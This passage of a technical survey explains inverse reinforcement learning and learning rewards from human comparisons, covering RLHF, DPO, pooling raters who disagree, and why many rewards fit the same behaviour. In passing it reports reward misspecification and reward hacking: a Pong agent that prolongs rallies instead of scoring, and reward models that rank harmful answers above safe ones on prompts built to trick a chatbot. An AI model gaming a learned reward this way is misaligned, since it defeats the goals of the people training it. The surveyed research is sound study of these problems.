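The 2008 version works less well when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 1 or a gamble that pays 0 or 2 with equal probability. The path formula gives the gamble a weight of (e⁰ + e²)/2 = 4.2 and the sure reward a weight of e = 2.7, so it predicts gambling 61% of the time even though both options pay 1 on average. In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues replaced path entropy with causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices. The predicted rate of gambling is then 50%, and the modelled agent is the soft-optimal one. The two versions agree when each action has only one possible outcome.

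### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the 2008 method on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments, which served as states, and 900,000 possible transitions between them. The reward had 22 features, which recorded the miles driven on each type of road and the number of each type of turn. After discarding trips that were too short, circular or noisy, the researchers used a fifth of the rest for training and kept 7,403 for testing. Each model was given the start and destination of a test trip and predicted the route.

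| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann-rational (better variant) | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum entropy model's lead was statistically significant on both measures, but its advantage over the Boltzmann-rational model was small. Expected travel time alone predicted most of the distance the taxi drivers covered. The learned weights were easy to interpret once converted to seconds. They included a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds per road segment, which discourages routes made up of many short roads.

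### One formula, two explanations

Choices vary in Rust's model because the agent has information that the observer lacks, and in the maximum entropy model because the agent receives a bonus for randomness. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the two models still give the same choice probabilities. The proof compares the models in a single state where the actions have values x₁, x₂ and so on, with α = 1.

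An agent that receives a bonus for entropy picks probabilities q to maximise Σ qₐxₐ + H(q), where xₐ is the value of action a and H is the entropy. Setting the derivative to zero makes qₐ proportional to exp(xₐ), and the maximum is log Σ exp(xₐ). An agent in the bus model adds an independent Gumbel shock to each value and takes the action with the highest total. Integrating over the shocks shows that action a has the highest total with probability exp(xₐ)/Σ exp(xₐ). If the shocks have mean zero, the highest total has mean log Σ exp(xₐ). Both agents therefore choose with the same probabilities and assign the same value to the state. By the Bellman equation, the same holds at every earlier decision.

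No amount of data on states and actions can therefore distinguish the two explanations, but the difference matters to a learner. If the variation in Zurcher's decisions is noise, a computer that replaced every engine at the best mileage would do better than he did. If it reflects what drivers told him, the computer would do worse unless it had their reports. Rawat and Rust prefer the economists' reading because they see no clear reason why a person would care about the entropy of a policy.

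### What a posterior adds

Maximum likelihood returns one reward, however weak the evidence for it. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, returns a probability for every candidate. It multiplies a prior over rewards by the likelihood under the Boltzmann-rational model, then rescales the results to add up to 1. With two candidates, this is a short calculation, as in the example of room A. With a continuous range of rewards, the method draws samples instead. It proposes a small change to the current reward, solves the MDP for the new one, and accepts or rejects the change at random, favouring more probable rewards. Over a long run, the time it spends near each reward is proportional to that reward's posterior probability.

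The posterior is useful when a learner has to act on weak evidence. Suppose the door between the rooms now opens on three attempts in four. Pushing until it opens is worth 0.29 from room A if candidate 1 is right and −0.29 if candidate 2 is right, while staying in A is worth 0. If the posterior gives candidate 1 a probability of 86% and candidate 2 a probability of 14%, pushing is better than staying, with an average value of 0.2. But the learner also knows that pushing has a 14% chance of doing harm, and it might wait for more data if waiting lost little value. Ten more choices with the same frequencies would reduce that chance to about 3%.

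If two rewards produce the same policy, more data cannot distinguish them, because every record is equally likely under both. Their relative odds remain those set by the prior. The prior can also influence the answer without researchers noticing. Rawat and Rust report that Ng and Russell's maximum margin method corresponds to finding the most probable reward under a prior that favours rewards close to zero, so researchers who used it in effect assumed that most rewards are small.

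### Learning from samples

All these methods solve an MDP, or a linear system as large as the state space, which is impossible for a robot arm whose joints can take any angle. Neural methods work from samples instead. Most also use a neural network to compute the reward, so nobody has to choose features by hand.

Guided cost learning, from 2016, keeps the maximum entropy gradient but estimates the expected part from paths that the learner generates. Because the learner's policy is not yet the right one, the method corrects the estimate by weighting each path by the exponential of its reward, divided by the probability that the learner would produce it. It trains the policy for only a few steps between changes to the reward, and returns both a reward and a policy.

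Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), also from 2016, sets up a contest. A classifier D(s,a) learns to tell the expert's states and actions from the learner's, while the learner practises until the classifier can't separate them. The learner's reward for each action is log D(s,a), which is high when the action looks like the expert's. For any given learner, the best classifier is

D(s,a) = d_E(s,a) / [d_E(s,a) + d_π(s,a)]

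where d_E and d_π are the discounted frequencies with which the expert and the learner visit state s and take action a. When the learner succeeds, the frequencies are equal, D is one half everywhere, and the reward is the same for every action. GAIL therefore returns a policy but no usable reward. Rawat and Rust describe a test in which researchers trained a simulated four-legged ant and then disabled two of its legs. The ant trained with GAIL failed completely.

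Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which followed in 2018, changes the form of the classifier so that a reward survives the contest:

D = exp(f) / [exp(f) + π(a|s)], with f = g(s,a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here π is the learner's policy, and g and h are neural networks. D still approaches one half as the learner improves, but f must now equal log π(a|s), which differs between actions. The term γh(s′) − h(s) is meant to absorb the long-term value of reaching each state, leaving the immediate reward in g. In the ant test, a learner that used g learned a new crawling gait. The proof that g matches the true reward up to a constant assumes deterministic transitions and a reward that depends only on the state.

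Researchers can use an estimated reward to predict what people would do under other conditions. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study in which Lee and colleagues used AIRL to estimate the rewards of serial fiction readers, with the chapters' text included in the state. Simulations with these rewards suggested that a publisher would earn more by charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving the weaker ones free.

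IQ-Learn avoids adversarial training by training a single network to represent the soft action values Q. The policy follows from the exponential rule, and rearranging the Bellman equation gives the reward, R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ × (average soft value of the next state). Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 result that GAIL and IQ-Learn leave Q undetermined for states and actions outside the expert's data. IQ-Learn's policy may therefore be useful in states the expert visited, but its reward is unreliable elsewhere.

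*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) reduces the problem to two routine tasks. The first is to train a classifier that predicts the expert's action from the state. The logarithm of its output, log π(a|s), is a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly. With this reward and α = 1, the soft value of every state is log Σ π(a|s) = log 1 = 0, so future states don't affect the agent's choice, and it takes each action with probability exp(log π) = π. This reward correctly ranks policies in the same environment but can fail if the environment changes.

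The second task is to turn log π into a reward that can transfer, which requires the observer to supply one fact about the reward in each state. Suppose a soft-optimal agent with α = 0.25 switches out of room A 69.4% of the time and almost never leaves B. The observer knows that staying has reward 0 in A and 1 in B. The exponential rule implies that α log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) for every action. For staying in A, this gives −0.296 = 0.5V(A) − V(A), so V(A) is 0.592. For staying in B, the left side is almost zero, so V(B) is 2. For switching out of A, −0.091 = R + 0.5 × 2 − 0.592, which gives R = −0.5, the original penalty. In larger problems, the method uses regression instead of solving these equations directly. In the paper's experiments, it recovered rewards more accurately than an earlier neural method that also relied on a known action, and it stayed accurate as the number of actions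 grew. Its accuracy still depends on the observer supplying correct facts about the reward.

### Routes for Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) combined several of these ideas at a much larger scale, with 360 million parameters, 110 million trips and an MDP with 200 million states. To make this feasible, the researchers divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each. They also shortened the slow part of the calculation by having their model driver choose randomly, as in the maximum entropy model, for only a fixed number of steps. The driver then takes the best remaining route, which ordinary route-finding software can compute quickly. The method reduces to maximum margin planning with no random steps, to the Boltzmann-rational model with one, and to maximum entropy with unlimited steps.

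The researchers learned a reward rather than a policy because a road segment's reward is the same wherever the driver is going, whereas a navigation policy depends on the destination. Google can therefore compute each segment's reward once, store it, and search for the best route whenever a user asks for one.

The reported gains of 16% for driving and 24% for two-wheelers are increases in how often the recommended route exactly matched the one the traveller took. For driving worldwide, the share of exact matches rose from 43% with travel time and hand-set penalties to 50% with the learned reward. The data came from people using the app's navigation at the time, so many were probably already following its directions. A match is therefore weaker evidence of what they wanted than a taxi driver's unaided choice would be.

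The study also compared noise models on a smaller set of cities. With the most flexible reward, the Boltzmann-rational, maximum entropy and combined models each matched between 49.9% and 50.3% of driving routes, while maximum margin planning matched 46.8%. With a simple weighted sum of features as the reward, the combined model matched only 45.5%. Allowing for noise helped, but the choice of noise model mattered much less than the flexibility of the reward.

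### Rewards written as code

People can't find out what drivers want by reading 360 million parameters. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a large language model to write the reward as a short Python program. The system gives the language model some states from expert demonstrations and random behaviour, and the model writes several programs that should give the expert states higher scores. The system rates each program with AIRL's classifier formula. It then gives the language model the better programs along with states that they scored wrongly, asks for revisions, and keeps the best, repeating these steps for up to a hundred rounds. It can also train an agent on the best program and use the agent's behaviour as new negative examples.

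With eight expert demonstrations per task, agents trained on these programs did about as well as agents trained on the true reward on most of 20 tasks in a simulated grid world. When a single reward had to cover many tasks, they succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for the true reward and 31% for GAIL, which had 2,000 demonstrations per task. The comparison was uneven because GAIL's classifier worked from images, while the programs read a grid of symbols. On a simulated humanoid, where the state is a long list of numbers, GAIL did better when it had 200 demonstrations. Sapora and colleagues attribute the method's efficiency to the language model's prior knowledge, which acts here as a Bayesian prior that nobody can write down.

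A reward program for the task of setting a timer on an Android phone shows the benefit of readable code. It gives 0.2 for opening the timer tab, up to 0.7 more for entering the right leading digits, and 100 once all the digits are correct. A reader can see that it gives the full 100 even if the timer never starts, and can decide whether that is acceptable. The program for a simulated hopping robot is just as readable but less informative. Its comments describe a bonus when the first two numbers in the state are negative, as they usually were in the expert's data, but the code subtracts points for both negative and positive values. Even if the code matched the comments, it would only describe what successful hopping looks like, without identifying the hopper's goal.

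The programs can also miss part of the goal. In a task that required opening two doors in a particular order, the language model often wrote rewards that ignored the order. In another task, moving two balls to different rooms, its rewards sometimes gave credit for picking the balls up and dropping them anywhere. The expert demonstrations were consistent with both these rewards and the intended ones. Sapora and colleagues found that a relevant example of failure, such as a run that opened the doors in the wrong order, easily corrected such errors.

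## Inferring preferences from comparisons and other choices

People can only demonstrate tasks they can perform. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip for a one-legged robot, but almost anyone can watch two of its attempts and pick the better one. Researchers use such judgements to learn a reward model, a function that scores outputs. They fit it much as they fit a reward to demonstrations, by maximising the likelihood of the choices people made.

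### The Bradley–Terry model

The standard model of these judgements comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If option x has reward r(x), a person prefers x to y with probability

P(x ≻ y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y))))

This is Boltzmann-rational choice between two options with β = 1. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. It equals 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when they differ by 1, 88% when they differ by 2 and 95% when they differ by 3. An observer uses the formula in reverse to infer the difference from the choices. If people choose x 73% of the time, the difference is the logarithm of the odds, log(73/27), which is about 1. Only differences in reward affect the choices, so the data can't fix the zero point of the scale.

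The model's predictions can be wrong. If people choose x over y 73% of the time and y over z 73% of the time, each reward difference is about 1. The difference between x and z is then about 2, so people should choose x over z 88% of the time. But real preferences sometimes form a circle, where people prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes such circles to people weighing a different quality in each comparison. No reward can reproduce a circle, but *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that when there are no circles, some reward fits the direction of every preference.

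### From comparisons to a trained policy

Researchers had already learned rewards from rankings in small problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) extended the approach to neural networks and much harder tasks. The system ran three processes at once. An agent practised a task by reinforcement learning, using a reward model's current scores as its reward. The system picked pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour, and a person marked the better clip, declared a tie or declined to judge. Training adjusted the reward model so that the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to the model's total score for each clip, better predicted these judgements. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because raters sometimes slip even when one clip is far better.

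On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough for agents to do nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the agents made progress on most games and matched ordinary reinforcement learning on some, but in Qbert they never beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. A typical comparison took raters three to five seconds, so each task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. The researchers then taught a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips in less than an hour, using 900 comparisons they made themselves.

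The researchers had to keep collecting judgements as the agent improved. When they collected them all at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, an agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

Chatbot developers use the same approach under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot to score well. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) describes comparisons as a key tool for both training and evaluating language models. The public leaderboard LM Arena, for example, ranks finished models by users' votes between pairs of answers. Researchers also use preferences to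 correct a hand-written reward, as in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025).

### The reward inside a trained language model

In RLHF, the chatbot maximises its average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. The penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new answer probabilities, π, have moved from the starting ones, π_ref. This β is unrelated to the constant in the Boltzmann rule. For a prompt x and an answer y, the best policy is

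π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged this to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Both answers in a comparison share a prompt, so the last term cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes the difference between their rewards. The likelihood of people's choices then depends only on the policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) maximises that likelihood by adjusting the language model itself, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on models with up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for summaries from standard RLHF.

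A model trained with DPO therefore has an implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), which anyone with access to both sets of probabilities can compute. It omits the term β log Z(x), which comparisons can't determine. Suppose β is 1, the starting model gives two answers a probability of 50% each, and their true rewards are 1 and 0. Training moves the probabilities to 73% and 27%, which gives implicit rewards of 0.38 and −0.62. The difference between them is correct, but both are 0.62 too low. If the true rewards had been 11 and 10, the trained model would be the same.

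The implicit reward thus shows which answer is better, but not whether either is good. A separate reward model fitted to comparisons has the same limitation. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this doesn't change the best policy, because the missing term is the same for every answer to a prompt. It would matter if someone used the scores to compare answers to different prompts.

### Treating other behaviour as a choice

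Corrections, instructions and switching a robot off also carry information about what people want. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all of these as choices from a set of options, each standing for a robot behaviour. In their model, the person picks an option by the Boltzmann rule, with β again as the constant and the reward of the behaviour it stands for in place of the action value. To interpret a new kind of evidence, an observer must specify the options and the behaviour each one stands for.

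| Evidence | Options | Behaviour that an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two runs on display | The run itself |
| Demonstration | Every run the person could have shown | The run itself |
| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly to follow the push |
| Switching off | Switch off, or do nothing | Stopping on the spot, or finishing the planned run |
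| Instruction | Everything the person might have said | Any run consistent with the words |
| Praise or punishment | Praise, or punish | The robot's run, or the run the person expected |

For example, suppose a robot thinks it equally likely that finishing its run is worth 2 more than stopping or 2 less. With β = 1, a person would switch it off 12% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second. If the person switches it off, the robot should assign an 88% probability to finishing being worse than stopping.

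An observer can combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their likelihoods, provided that each choice is independent of the others given the reward. It can also calculate which kind of evidence would teach it most. In experiments by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were most informative at the start, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning.

In a comparison the observer knows the options, but in most other cases it has to guess them, and a wrong guess can lead to a false conclusion. Suppose a woman walks home along a main road because the gate to the park is locked. A robot that thinks the gate was open will conclude that she prefers the road, and it may lead her that way even when she could cross the park. The opposite error does less harm. If she crosses the park when both routes are open, and the robot thinks the park was her only way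 home, it learns nothing from her choice. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) also found that some errors could be particularly damaging while others did no harm on average. It suggests that a robot could look for implausible combinations of options and choices, then check with the person.

### What comparisons add to demonstrations

Some rewards that produce identical behaviour lead to different comparisons. In the two rooms, the original rewards are 0 for staying in A, −0.5 for leaving A, 1 for staying in B and 0 for leaving B. If these became 0, 0, 0.5 and −1, a Boltzmann-rational agent would behave as before, because the lower rewards in B would offset the higher reward for leaving A. No number of demonstrations could distinguish the two sets of rewards. But suppose someone compares one step of staying in A with one step of leaving it, judging each by its reward.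 With β = 1, they would choose staying 62% of the time under the original rewards and 50% under the new ones.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If people's errors follow the Boltzmann formula exactly, unlimited comparisons between fragments of behaviour determine the reward of every possible transition. Demonstrations by a Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal agent do not rule out changes like the one above, which is an example of potential shaping. The proof allows fragments of any length, including an empty one, and comparisons with the empty fragment fix the reward's zero point. If people compare only complete runs from the starting state, their comparisons do not rule out all potential shaping.

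The errors matter because a person who never makes any reveals only how they rank the outcomes. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 or winning a prize. A person who always picks the higher reward ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10, so the ranking doesn't show whether to take it.

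Comparing only clips of equal length leaves another part of the reward undetermined, because adding the same number to the reward for every step doesn't change any of the comparisons. That number can change behaviour when reaching a goal ends the episode. A robot that loses 1 per step will hurry to the goal, but if it gains 1 per step instead, it will avoid the goal forever. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes from their tasks, which also avoids this problem.

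### Summed reward or regret?

These results assume that people judge a clip by the sum of the rewards in it. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. They define the regret of a clip as the total value lost by its actions compared with the best ones:

regret = Σ [V(s) − Q(s,a)]

In room A, leaving gives an immediate reward of −0.5 but is the best action, so its regret is 0. Staying gives an immediate reward of 0 but has a regret of 0.25. If people compared one-step clips of the two actions, those who judged by summed reward would prefer staying 62% of the time, while those who judged by regret would prefer leaving 56% of the time.

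To test this, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a game in which a delivery van crosses a 10 × 10 grid, with all rewards in dollars. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 judgements from 50 people. The regret model predicted these judgements better, with an average loss (lower is better) of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. It also led to near-optimal driving more often when there were few judgements, though both models did well when there were many. The evidence comes from one game, and the regret model relies on people being able to recognise good decisions, which is less likely in unfamiliar tasks.

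If people judge by regret, a reward model fitted in the usual way learns how much value each action loses relative to the best one, rather than its reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, prove that maximising this quantity still gives optimal behaviour in the same environment, if the model has learned it accurately. This may explain why the usual method works well even if its assumption about people is wrong.

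But a Boltzmann-rational agent's demonstrations reveal the same quantity, so the comparisons would lose their advantage. The learned reward could also fail to transfer. In room A, the learned reward would be 0 for leaving and −0.25 for staying, so the learner would keep pushing if the door began to stick.

Researchers have since proposed other rules. *SP3O* (2026) uses one that falls between summed reward and regret. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to change how people judge clips. When they showed people each clip's summed reward or regret, or trained them to judge by one of these measures, the judgements closely followed the measure shown or taught. Changing only the wording of the question had a less consistent effect. The choice of rule matters less for most chatbot training, where people compare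 single answers and the rules largely coincide.

### Pooling people who disagree

Reward models usually combine judgements from many people, whose preferences may differ. Suppose 60% of people value option A at 1 and option B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 3. If everyone picks the option they value more, A wins 60% of comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry model gives it a reward 0.4 higher than B's. But B has the higher average value, at 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 compared with 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for A.

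More voters would not help, because the votes don't show how much the minority cares. If the minority valued B at only 0.5, B's average value would be 0.2 and the votes would be the same. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from such data. They also prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. This ranking matches the order of average values if disagreement affects every option in the same way, but not in general.

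In their example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps the majority a little and harms poorer students a lot. Raters may also have a reason to misreport their preferences, as voters do under the Borda rule.

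*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a proof by Ge and colleagues that, when the reward must be a weighted sum of features, applying the Bradley–Terry method to pooled comparisons can rank one option above another even when every rater prefers the second.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of possible values for each option, which can at least reveal disagreement. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful of two chatbot responses and others the less harmful one, without giving the model each rater's criterion. They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one on 25% of these prompts. A model that estimated ranges did so on 13% when it scored each answer near the bottom of its range, and its accuracy at judging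 helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. Without this cautious scoring, it ranked the harmful answer higher on 32% of the prompts, so the improvement came from penalising answers on which the raters' criteria conflicted.

Recovering the averages requires more information from each person. If people choose noisily, asking the same person repeatedly can show how strongly they feel. In the example with A and B, a Bradley–Terry chooser in the majority would pick A 73% of the time, which implies a difference of 1. One in the minority would pick B 95% of the time, which implies a difference of 3. Averaging these differences across the population gives B's correct average lead, 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

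Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap between two options' average values. Halving the gap adds only a fixed number of repeats. Averaging each person's most likely values can need about four times as many repeats, because limiting those values to the permitted range introduces a bias that adding more people does not remove. Existing data rarely contain enough repeats. For example, one LM Arena dataset from January 2024 had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three per user.

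*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) instead uses how long people take to decide, on the theory that they choose faster when the difference between the options matters more to them. Both methods assume that everyone is equally careful. If some people are more consistent or decisive than others, an observer could mistake this for stronger preferences and give those people too much weight in the average.

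## Why many rewards explain the same behaviour

The methods described so far work from limited records and simplified models of people. But an observer could not work out the reward even if they knew exactly how often the agent takes each action in each state, where every action leads, the discount factor and the correct behavioural model. Some of the remaining uncertainty makes no difference when using the reward, but the rest can lead a learner to do the opposite of what the agent would want.

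### Scale and zero point

Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged in any environment. Adding the same number to every reward also leaves it unchanged, as long as no action can end the process early. Not knowing a reward's scale or zero point is therefore mostly harmless.

If an agent is noisy, an observer who knows how noisy it is can infer the scale of its rewards. In the two rooms, a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 4 leaves room A 73% of the time, and would leave 88% of the time if every reward doubled. But an observer who also had to estimate β could not tell doubled rewards from a doubled β.

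### Potential shaping

The more troublesome ambiguity comes from potential shaping. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and change the reward to

R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

where E averages over the possible next states. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced this change in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, for designers who want to speed up learning by adding rewards for progress without changing which behaviour is best.

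The policy stays the same because shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s). To prove this, let V and Q be the optimal values under R, and guess that the values under R′ are V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s). The value of taking action a under R′ is then

R(s,a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) + γE[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

because the two terms in Φ(s′) cancel. The maximum over actions is V(s) − Φ(s), which is the guess, so V′ solves the Bellman equation for R′. That equation has only one solution, so the guess is right.

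An optimal agent therefore prefers the same actions as before. A Boltzmann-rational agent also keeps the same choice probabilities, because the factor exp(−βΦ(s)) cancels from the numerator and denominator of its choice rule. Kang proves the same result for soft-optimal agents, using the fact that subtracting a number from every action value also subtracts it from the smoothed maximum.

In the two rooms, let Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 4, with the discount factor still at 0.5.

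| Room | Action | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original action value | Shaped action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A | switch | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | stay | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| B | switch | 0 | −4 | 0.25 | −3.75 |

Both values in room B fall by 4, and those in room A do not change. Staying in B still beats leaving by 1.75, and leaving A still beats staying by 0.25. But the agent's motives look very different under the two sets of rewards. Under the original rewards, the agent accepts a small penalty to reach a room it likes. Under the shaped rewards, it enjoys going through the door, dislikes being in B, and stays there only because leaving would be worse.

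### One free number per state

Cao and colleagues found a formula for every reward that could explain a soft-optimal agent's policy. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, the reward

r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

produces the policy π, where α is the weight on the agent's bonus for randomness. The function v turns out to be the agent's value function. To check this, suppose that the next state is worth v(s′). The value of an action is then r(s,a) + γE[v(s′)] = α log π(a|s) + v(s). The smoothed maximum of these action values is v(s) + α log Σₐ π(a|s), and the last term is zero because the probabilities add up to 1. So v solves the soft Bellman equation, and the exponential choice rule gives back π.

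The formula also gives every reward that produces π. Under any such reward, α log π(a|s) equals Q(s,a) − V(s), and rearranging this gives the formula with v = V. The policy therefore shows how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not how good it is to be in that state.

Here are three choices of v for the soft-optimal agent in the two rooms, with α = 0.25. Under all three sets of rewards, the agent switches out of A 69% of the time and almost never leaves B.

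| Room | Action | v(A) = 0.59, v(B) = 2 | v(A) = 0.59, v(B) = −2 | v(A) = v(B) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 0 | 0 | −0.30 |
| A | switch | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.09 |
| B | stay | 1 | −1 | 0.00 |
| B | switch | 0 | −4 | −1.70 |

The first set is the original reward and the second is the shaped one. The third is α log π, which comes directly from a classifier of the agent's actions. An agent with this reward has no reason to look ahead. Cao and colleagues argue that many maximum entropy methods implicitly assume the demonstrator is short-sighted in this way.

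Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies k − 1 independent probabilities per state, or n(k − 1) in total. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state. The two rooms have four rewards and two independent observable probabilities, so two numbers stay free. Rust's model of Harold Zurcher's bus engines had 90 mileage intervals and two actions, so 90 of its 180 rewards would have stayed free if he had not assumed a fixed replacement cost and a simple shape for the operating costs.

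The formula holds for any discount factor, so behaviour in one environment does not reveal how far ahead the agent looks either. This is why Rust could not tell whether Zurcher was far-sighted or short-sighted once he let the cost curve take any shape.

Economists knew about the problem long before machine learning researchers characterised it. As Kang explains, Magnac and Thesmar proved in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002) that, in models like Rust's, if two rewards give the same choice probabilities with the same transitions and discount factor, they differ only by a potential. Cao and colleagues gave the corresponding result for soft-optimal agents almost two decades later.

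### When the door breaks

Suppose the door between the rooms jams, so that an agent that tries to switch out of A ends up back in A. Under the original rewards, each attempt gives −0.5 and staying gives 0, so the best policy is to stay, with a return of 0. Under the shaped rewards, each attempt gives 1.5 and staying gives 0, so the best policy is to try the door forever. A learner that followed this policy would expect a return of 1.5/(1 − 0.5) = 3, but its return under the original rewards would be −0.5/(1 − 0.5) = −1.

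Shaping had added 2 to the reward for leaving A and subtracted 2 from the reward for each step spent in B. While the door worked, these changes cancelled out, because the discounted total of losing 2 at every step in B is 4, and discounting that for the one-step delay before reaching B halves it to 2. With the door jammed, the learner keeps collecting the extra 2 and never reaches B, where it would lose it again.

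The shaped rewards are no better for predicting what the observed agent would do. At the jammed door, a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 4 would try to switch 12% of the time under the original rewards and 99.8% of the time under the shaped ones. Briefly observing the agent there would distinguish the two sets of rewards, and the next section discusses observing the same agent in several environments as one remedy.

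The problem also arises without extreme rewards. Suppose the observer knows that every reward lies between −1 and 1. Rewards of 0.25 for staying in A, 0.375 for leaving A, 0.625 for staying in B and −1 for leaving B are within this range and produce the original behaviour. With the door jammed, they also make it best to keep trying, as do the rewards in the last column of the table above.

The mistake may be to reward the attempt to switch rather than the arrival in B. If the reward can depend on the next state, the shaping term for an attempt that ends in A is 0.5 × 0 − 0 = 0, so a failed attempt still costs 0.5 and the learner stays in A. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential shaping in this form preserves the best policy whatever the transition probabilities.

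But the observer never saw an attempt fail while the door worked. The agent would have behaved the same whether the reward for such a failure was −0.5 or 100. A more detailed reward gives the observer more to infer from the same evidence.

The same difficulty arises if the observer did see some failures. Suppose the door originally opened on three attempts in four. Raising the reward for a successful attempt by 1 and lowering the reward for a failed one by 3 leaves the average unchanged, since 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, so the behaviour stays the same. If the door later opens only half the time, the same change lowers the average by 1. Skalse and Abate call reward changes that preserve the average under the original probabilities S′-redistribution. They prove that when rewards can depend on the next state, two rewards give a Boltzmann-rational agent the same policy exactly when some combination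 of potential shaping and S′-redistribution turns one into the other. The same is true of a soft-optimal agent.

### Small changes to the environment

Skalse and Abate prove that behaviour observed in one environment does not guarantee that the inferred reward will be even roughly right in a similar one. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where the rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. If the transition probabilities change at all, even in one state, then for any observed policy there are two rewards compatible with it whose distance in the new environment is arbitrarily close to 1.

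This is possible because an S′-redistribution can be arbitrarily large. If the door's success rate drops from 75% to 74%, the redistribution above lowers the average reward for an attempt by only 0.04. A redistribution a hundred times larger fits the old behaviour equally well and lowers the average by 4, which is enough to reverse the decision.

Changing the discount factor causes the same problem if the agent's actions affect where it goes. Suppose the observed agent discounts by γ₁ and a learner uses the inferred reward with γ₂. Shaping that cancelled out for the agent then gives the learner an extra reward of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′) each time it arrives in s′, which can also be arbitrarily large.

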